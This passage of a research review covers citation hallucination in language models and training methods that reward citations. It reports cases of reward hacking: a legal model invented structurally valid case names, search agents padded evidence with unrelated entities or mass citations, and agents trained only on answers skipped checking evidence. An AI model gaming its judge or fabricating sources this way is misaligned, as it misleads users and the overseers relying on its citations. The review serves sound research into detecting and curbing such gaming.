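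Dead and invented links are easier to fix because a program can test whether a page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of links that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

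The final rates may be a little higher than reported. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were hallucinated, which is impossible if only 0.6% failed to resolve, since hallucinated links are a subset of those that fail to resolve. If the 0.6% covers only pages that once existed, the total is about 2.4%, still far below 16.0%. The same checker guided and scored the corrections, but this matters less than it would for a judge of whether sources support claims, because whether a page loads is mostly a matter of fact. The bigger limitation is that a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the claim.

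Even with the checker, 7.5% of the final links from GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, were dead. The model kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

Deleting unsupported claims reliably raises the share of claims that the sources support, but it can make the report less complete. In Chaganti's tests, the repaired reports cited fewer of the right papers.

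### Training on citation scores

A model can learn to cite from its own better attempts. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, using a method they called START. To create its first training examples, the model writes an answer from memory, splits it into claims, and invents documents containing those claims, so the correct citations are known in advance.

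In each later round, the model writes several answers to each question. An answer can serve as a good example only if TRUE, the classifier used in ALCE, accepts every statement in it. Passing answers rank higher if they cover more of the reference claims and depend less on irrelevant documents. The model then trains on the best answers and on comparisons between them and worse ones.

| Stage | ASQA, citation F1 | ASQA, correctness | ELI5, citation F1 | ELI5, correctness |
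|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first examples | 23.5 | 39.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Round 1 | 72.0 | 42.2 | 48.9 | 11.3 |
| Round 2 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 65.3 | 10.0 |
| Round 3 | 80.0 | 44.2 | 65.6 | 9.6 |

On ASQA, whose questions have short factual answers, the answers improved along with citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall. On ELI5, which asks for longer explanations, the answers covered a smaller share of the expected points with each round, even though the reward included coverage.

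TRUE also produced the citation scores in the table, so the model may have partly learned what TRUE accepts. Human ratings partly ease this concern, since annotators found full support for 76.2% of the final model's statements, compared with 68.5% for ChatGPT and 58.4% for a rival training method. But they read only 30 answers per system and none from the earlier rounds, so their ratings don't measure how much of the rise from 23.5 to 80.0 was real.

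*SelfCite* (2025) scores citations without a separate judge. It removes the cited sentences from the context and measures how much the model's probability of writing the same statement changes. A sharp drop means the model was probably relying on those sentences. The method can use this score to pick the best of several sets of citations or to train the model. The score tests whether the model used the source more than whether the source supports the statement, and like other tests that remove a source, it is less reliable for facts the model already knows.

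### Rewarding evidence in a search agent

When training rewards only correct answers, a search agent that can guess the answer earns no extra reward for collecting evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for cited evidence and compared training with and without it, using the same starting model and the same 2,234 questions.

Suppose a question asks for a film whose director was born in a port city and whose composer taught at a conservatory founded in the 1860s. A language model first breaks the question into six statements with blanks for the names:

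1. [Director] directed [film].
2. [Director] was born in [city].
3. [City] is a port.
4. [Composer] wrote the music for [film].
5. [Composer] taught at [conservatory].
6. [Conservatory] dates from the 1860s.

The agent searches and writes an answer with citations, and a judge model then scores it in three steps.

**Names.** The judge checks which blanks the answer fills. If the agent never names the conservatory, statements 5 and 6 fail.

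**Support.** The judge fills in the names and checks each remaining statement against the text the agent retrieved from its cited pages. Suppose the pages support statements 2, 3 and 4 but don't include the name of the film's director.

**Connection.** A program keeps only the supported statements that link to the answer through shared names. It keeps statement 4, which mentions the film, and drops statements 2 and 3, which describe a director whom no supported statement connects to the film.

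The evidence score is therefore 1/6. The method divides it by the best evidence score among the agent's attempts at the same question. If the best is 3/6, the normalized score E is 1/3. With A equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × E.

This attempt gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8 if its answer is right. A correct answer with no evidence gets 0.7, one with the best evidence in the group gets 1, and a wrong answer gets 0 however well the agent cites it.

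The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter agent. Accuracy is measured on BrowseComp with the longer of two limits on how much the agent could read and write. The other columns cover questions that all three versions solved, and count statements out of an average of 10.1.

| Training | Accuracy | Names found | Supported | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
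| Reward for the answer alone | 18.9% | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reward for answer and evidence | 24.8% | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The agent trained with the evidence reward made 1.3 more supported statements per question than the one trained with the answer-only reward, but only 0.4 more than the agent made before either kind of training. Much of the gap between the two rewards therefore arose because answer-only training lowered the count, by about 0.9. The agent trained on answers alone learned to take shortcuts, often settling on an answer after checking only the last few clues. The agent trained on evidence made more tool calls as training went on, so it also costs more to run.

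An agent can easily exploit such a reward when parts of the method are left out. Without the connection step, a 4-billion-parameter agent learned to name things that fit single statements but were unrelated to the answer, and its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Rewarding evidence for wrong answers as well lowered it to 13.3%. The researchers also had to limit the judge to 20 cited pages per answer, because an agent could otherwise gain by citing a huge number.

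The support counts in the table use the same kind of rubric as the reward. The researchers checked the judge by hand, and it was right about support for 95.1% of 164 statements. But those statements came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the trained agent had found ways to mislead the judge. The support step also pools all the cited pages, so an agent can earn the reward while citing the wrong page for a claim. The accuracy gain is more secure because a different model graded the answers against a reference.

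Open-ended reports have no single right answer to base the reward on. *DR Tulu* (2025) scores each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and separately checks whether the cited text is relevant. Both checks combine all the snippets cited for a claim, so a useless citation beside a good one may go unpenalized. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives citation quality a weight of 0.2 in its total reward, the same as correct formatting, while the content rubric gets 0.5. An agent trained this way could gain more by covering another point than by improving the citations for existing ones. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s training took about 750 GPU-hours, roughly a thirteenth of what *DR Tulu* used.

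### When a model learns to satisfy the judge

A reward that checks only the form of a citation teaches a model to write text that looks like a citation, whether or not the source exists. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal model without retrieval and rewarded it for producing citations. The average number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. In a sample of 84 answers, all 12 case names found after training passed a check of their structure. One, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, and another, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case "Bowers v. Hardwick". Some of the others may be shortened names of real cases, so the 12 may not all be fabrications, but the reward could not distinguish real cases from invented ones.

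Models might also invent citations because they can't remember real ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out a way to separate the two explanations. It compares versions of the same model from before and after each training stage, on questions whose sources are well known, obscure or nonexistent. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should do so about equally often for obscure and nonexistent ones. If training is responsible, fabrication should increase from one stage to the next.

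Judging support instead of form makes the reward harder to exploit, but the judge's errors still affect what the model learns. Leung and colleagues cite evidence that an imperfect judge can improve a model as long as its verdicts point in the right direction. But if a lenient judge accepts claims that go slightly beyond the source, an agent can increase its reward by making them. A strict judge that rejects good paraphrases encourages the agent to copy the source's wording or make fewer claims. Copying and making fewer claims both raise the support score, as ALCE's copying test and the experiments in *From Refuse to Richness* showed.

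Researchers can detect some of this by keeping one judge out of training, as Chaganti did by using small verifiers only for scoring. But the held-out judge may miss the same errors as the one used in training, so people also need to label a sample of the trained model's reports and count how many of the expected points are missing.
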